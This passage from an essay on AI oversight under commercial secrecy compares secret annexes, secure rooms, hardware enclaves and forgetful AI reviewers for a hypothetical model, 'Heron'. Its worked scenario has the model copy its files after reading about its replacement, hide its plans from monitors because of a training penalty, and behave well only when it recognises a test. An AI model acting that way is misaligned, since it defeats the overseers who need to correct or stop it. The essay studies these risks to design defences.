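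The company can put its evidence about the reasoning in a secret annex and clear two reviewers to read it and sign a statement for everyone else. The reviewers should state whether a reader who knew the hidden facts would reach a different conclusion about using Heron. If they state only that the redactions are reasonable, they may mean just that the company has a good commercial motive for them, and it could have such a motive for hiding the very fact that ruins its argument.

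An honest reviewer who read about the penalty would refuse to sign. The refusal would tell the other reviewers that something was wrong with the claim about reasoning, and a rival who heard about it would learn a little too, but it wouldn't reveal the recipe to any of them. Reviewers would probably still miss the bug, because the annex would repeat the figure that the twelve believed.

The company could also rewrite the safety case so that it doesn't depend on the secret. It would assume that Heron's written reasoning was worthless, then ask whether the other three claims were enough. LA-602 similarly assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. If the case still holds, the forty reviewers can judge it without hearing about the penalty, and it no longer matters how often the penalty applied. But this would require tighter restrictions on Heron than might be necessary. The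 case would fail for a model capable enough to get around any practical restriction, and the company would then have to stop using that model or find better evidence about its aims.

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* is an example of a report with a secret part, and METR read it in full. The stakes of the review were low because Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4 was below the capability level at which its policy would have relied on such a report.

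All this assumes that the company has a convincing safety argument to divide into secret and open parts. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

### Explaining the rule

Suppose the company tells its engineers never to let Heron edit the monitoring program. An engineer in a hurry might still let Heron change a settings file that the program reads, because the rule doesn't mention it. If she knew the company was worried that Heron might avoid being noticed, she would be more likely to see that the settings file mattered just as much. Feynman made the same argument to the colonel at Oak Ridge.

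The company can explain the rule without revealing the secret. METR has already explained publicly that training can teach a model to hide its plans instead of abandoning them, so a rival would learn nothing from hearing the company repeat it. The company need not say whether this happened to Heron. It should apply the rule to all its models, because a special rule for Heron would hint that it had.

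With this explanation, thousands of employees could recognise that a copied file is worth reporting. If enough of them reported copies, somebody might notice that each copy followed a document about replacing Heron, and so find the trigger, but they would not find the bug. A general warning can also be too vague to act on, and people who understand a danger sometimes go along with it anyway, as the observers in Louis Slotin's laboratory did.

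### Asking the model questions

Testers who can send Heron tasks but cannot copy its weights have the best chance of finding the trigger deliberately. Suppose one ordinary task in 100,000 includes a document about replacing the model. A tester who picked tasks at random would need about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing Heron copy a file. A tester who thought to write such a document might need only a few. Adding testers with different ideas would therefore help more than running more tests, as long as Heron did not recognise the tests and avoid copying files during them.

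A company can arrange outside testing quickly. According to CEPA, a think tank, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to evaluate Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Within a week, the institute published an evaluation warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

Testers also have secrets to protect, because a company can read the questions they send to its servers and may later train on them, by accident or on purpose. The next model would then do well on the test without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of test questions leaking into the training of about half of the 31 models it examined. A company's promise not to keep logs helps only if the testers trust the company.

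However many questions they asked Heron, the reviewers would not learn how often the penalty applied in training. They might suspect from its answers that something had gone wrong, but they would need the records to find the bug.

### A secure room

A reviewer could read those records in a guarded room, on a computer with no outside connection. She would leave her phone at the door and her notes in a safe.

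She could search the records for every use of the penalty and find that it had affected one task in ten. If she also knew how the monitoring team worked, she would see the gap. The room would protect the weights, but she would still leave with a good idea of how the company had trained Heron.

The company also controls what is on the computer the reviewer uses and what happens to her notes. If it left out the records of one training stage, she might never know. Security staff who removed secrets from her notes could also remove criticism. They should have to log every deletion, so that a panel member could read the original and check whether they had removed more than secrets.

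METR's stay at Anthropic is the closest published example at an AI company. Anthropic could trust six carefully chosen people with confidential data, but it could not safely give 10,000 people the same access.

### Checks inside protected hardware

The reviewer in the secure room needs only one number, but she has to read the company's training records to get it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this the bundling problem. For example, someone who checks a driving licence to see whether a customer is old enough also learns everything else on the card. The paper also describes two related problems. One is the copy problem, in which a person who has shared information can no longer control what the recipient does with it. The other is that an overseer who receives secrets to prevent misuse could misuse them too, so somebody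 has to watch the overseer.

They aim for structured transparency, a system that enforces agreed standards about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents. They divide this goal into five parts, which would apply to Heron as follows.

| Part of structured transparency | What it would mean for Heron |
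|---|---|
| Input privacy | A reviewer can run a check on the training records without reading them |
| Output privacy | She cannot work out the rest of the recipe from the result |
| Input verification | She can tell that the records and the model are the real ones |
| Output verification | She can tell that the computer ran the check she agreed to |
| Flow governance | Neither she nor the company can change the check, or who gets the result, without the other |

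*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same framework to AI oversight. At the time, nobody had tried the framework on an AI company's secrets.

The main tool for this is the secure enclave, a chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone verify the chip's signature. Each time the enclave starts, the chip makes a new key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. The chip also calculates and signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to the software would change the hash, so the company and the reviewer each send in their secrets only if the hash matches the one they expect.

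*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. Neither organisation risked a real secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. Each side first published a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the original. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. The computers ran for 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

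Google DeepMind tried the process on a real model in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the purpose to stopping a student from seeing the exam questions in advance. AVERI, an institute that works on evaluating AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own private questions. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

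Both sides have to approve the programs that run in the enclave, which is difficult when the programs are secret too. The software therefore lets each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only basic operations from an agreed list. Such a list includes adding two tables of numbers but not sending a message over a network. A reviewer can then be fairly sure that the hidden code will not send her questions to anyone, even though she doesn't know what it does.

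In the Gemini test this safeguard was incomplete, because AVERI could not check all of the model's software. Rewriting it to use only public components would have taken too much engineering. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI went ahead. An enclave's security also depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against the user. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that checked the chip's signature. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI therefore had to trust Google more. The test protected Google's secrets better than AVERI's, though AVERI was still safer than if it had sent its questions in plain text.

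Model size is another obstacle. The test used one Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A two-terabyte model would need 25 such chips just to hold its weights, and in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between chips could reveal how the model works. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

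For Heron, the panel and the twelve could agree on a program that counts how often the penalty applied and reports the result to two panel members. They would see 10 per cent instead of the expected 0.1 per cent and learn of the bug, without anyone new reading the recipe. Outside testers could use a second enclave to look for the trigger with questions that the company could not see. But an enclave helps only once somebody has thought of a precise question, such as how often the penalty applied, and the monitoring gap exists because nobody has asked one.

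The enclave can stop a reviewer from learning more than the agreed answer, but that answer may itself be a secret, so the project still has to decide who may hear it. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so a dishonest reviewer would need hundreds of well-chosen questions to steal a 200-character recipe, even if it were compressed. But she could learn with a single question whether training had penalised suspicious reasoning, a fact worth $1 million to a rival in the earlier example.

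A signed fingerprint also doesn't show that the company loaded the right material. The company could test a well-behaved model in the enclave and use a different one at work, or supply records with a week missing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe separate tasks for inspectors, who would have to test the model that a developer declares, check that this model produced the outputs attributed to it, and look for computers running anything undeclared. They think it will probably remain possible to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and would add staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers. An employee who knew about the second model could expose a fraud that the enclave would miss.

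### AI reviewers that forget

An AI model could read all of Heron's training records, answer a question about them and keep nothing. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a regulator that wants to know whether a business protects its customers' data. The regulator and the business agree on a model, its instructions, what it may read and which answers it may give. The model reads the business's code and databases, then answers only yes or no.

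Such a reviewer can handle a vaguer question than a counting program can. The panel could ask whether anything in Heron's training makes its written reasoning unreliable as evidence, without anyone having to mention the penalty first. A capable model might find both the penalty and the bug, and, if it also read the monitoring team's plans, the gap between them. It could read 20 compartments without any one person having to learn the secrets in all of them.

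The project has to be sure that the model forgets. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited commercial AI assistants that store facts about their users in a long-term memory. After the researchers deleted the chat history but left this memory on, ChatGPT still disclosed information about drug use. Microsoft's Copilot denied having a user's birth date when asked directly, then revealed it under a less direct test. A project should therefore use a fresh copy of a model with no such memory and destroy everything the copy wrote, instead of asking it what it remembers. Shumailov and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protected graphics chips of the time did not guarantee that no data would remain, and that operators might have to switch them off and on between uses.

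A model that forgets can still reveal secrets in its answers, especially if it may write more than yes or no. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) ran three small models in enclaves and gave them documents with sensitive details to protect. When asked questions designed to extract those details, the unprotected models revealed them in 59 to 100 per cent of cases, counting paraphrases. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second program that checked each answer and rewrote it if necessary. Together, these measures cut the rate to between 1 and 3 per cent. The training alone was less reliable, and it made one model more likely to reveal details when the questions were indirect.

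At a 2 per cent leak rate, someone who asks 50 hostile questions has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one secret, if the attempts are independent. So the panel should agree on a small number of questions beforehand. The defences also slowed answers down, from two or three seconds to about ten with the check, and to about 40 if the program had to rewrite the answer.

A yes-or-no answer gives away less but is hard to judge. Shumailov and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could tell if maps of connected points followed a simple colouring rule. Its yes answers were right 83 per cent of the time, but it recognised only 14 per cent of the maps that followed the rule. Current models would do far better, but the same pattern would be dangerous in a safety reviewer. If the reviewer found only 14 per cent of the problems put in front of it, a "no" would mean very little, and the panel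 could not tell this from the answer. The company would first have to measure the reviewer by planting known problems in old training records and counting how many it found.

### Reviewers with the same faults

Another of the company's own models would be the most convenient reviewer for Heron but also one of the worst, because the company may have trained it with the same penalty. If so, it might treat the absence of suspicious reasoning as a good sign, or it might have the same trigger as Heron and some reason not to report it.

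Anthropic has tested whether its models judge a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the earlier Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The result is mildly reassuring about favouritism but provides little evidence about shared blind spots, because a model can judge other Claude models fairly and still miss the same problems they miss.

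A reviewer from a different developer is less likely to have the same faults. For this reason, when Duddu and He needed a model to judge whether an answer had leaked something, they chose one from a different family. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, is also the easiest kind to check in an enclave. But an attacker can practise on an open model in private until they find text that fools it, and some of the text this reviewer reads would be written by Heron. The company could instead use a rival's closed model, but the rival would want to keep its weights secret and the company its training records. Double-blind enclaves are meant to solve this problem, though there is no evidence yet that two leading AI companies have tried using one together.

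Martin and Mercer argue that organisations should treat an AI system with trusted access as a possible insider threat, much as they would an employee. Outsiders might subvert it with covert instructions or poisoned training data. An AI reviewer with access to every compartment would be an obvious target. Wiping it would limit what it could leak, but it could still do harm by giving a false verdict.

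Wiping the model also removes a safeguard that a human reviewer provides, since a person whom managers ignore can appeal, resign or go to the authorities, and can say years later what she saw. The model's answer should therefore go to the panel and the twelve at the same time, and the panel should keep the records sealed so that a second reviewer can repeat the work.

### A combination for Heron

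The table compares the designs on the three invented faults.

| Design | What reviewers see | What could leak | What it would probably find | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion behind a fence | An outline of everyone's work | The outline, through any of dozens of people | Monitoring gap | At Los Alamos |
| Panel with a right of entry | Any compartment, on request | Several secrets through one person | Monitoring gap; the bug with expert help | In part, by nuclear safety bodies |
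| Reviewers from other compartments | One compartment besides their own | Two secrets through one person | Monitoring gap | By chance, at Oak Ridge |
| Safety case with a secret annex | Most of the argument; a few see the rest | The annex, through those few | Monitoring gap | By Anthropic and METR |
| Explaining the rule | A general reason and the model's daily behaviour | Hints about the method | The trigger, with luck | At Oak Ridge |
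| Questions without a copy | The model's answers | Some of its abilities, through imitation; the testers' questions | The trigger, if someone thinks of the right test | Widely |
| Secure room | Training records | Whatever a reader remembers | The bug | Roughly, by METR at Anthropic |
| Enclave | Only the agreed result | The result; more if the hardware or code is faulty | The bug or the trigger, if someone asks the right question | On a small Google model |
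| AI reviewer that forgets | The model sees everything; people see its answer | Details in its answers | The gap and the bug, if it is capable and independent | In small experiments |

Most of these designs are easy enough to use together. When the engineer reported the copied files, the company would stop Heron's work and call the panel. One panel member and one person from the monitoring team would visit the twelve people in the compartment and discover the gap. Adding these two people would raise the compartment's yearly leak risk from 2.4 to 2.8 per cent. The company would then rewrite the safety case on the assumption that Heron's reasoning was worthless, and give the new version to the forty reviewers.

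Meanwhile an AI reviewer from another developer would read the training records in an enclave. If it found anything odd about the penalty, a simple program could count how often the penalty had applied and show the result to the two people already in the compartment. Anyone can check a counting program, so they would not have to rely on the AI reviewer's judgement. Outside testers would look for the trigger with questions the company could not read. Everyone who worked with the company's models would be told why a copied file mattered.

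The company should not start using Heron again merely because it has fixed the gap and the bug, since neither explains why Heron copied the files. If the testers do not find the trigger, the company has to assume that there is one and ask whether the remaining restrictions would contain Heron if it were triggered. Those restrictions might be enough for a model that writes code on isolated servers, but they would be much less convincing for one that helps to train its successor.

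This combination would still miss some errors. Heron might recognise every test and behave well only during testing. The company might have lost or altered the records that the AI reviewer read, in which case even precise checks would examine the wrong material. The panel might be unaware of a compartment, perhaps one where a small team was already using a copy of Heron for something else. The panel, the testers and the AI reviewer might all have learned the same mistaken belief about what such a model can do from the same published research. And unless the panel's decision is binding, the chief executive could understand its objections and still keep using Heron.
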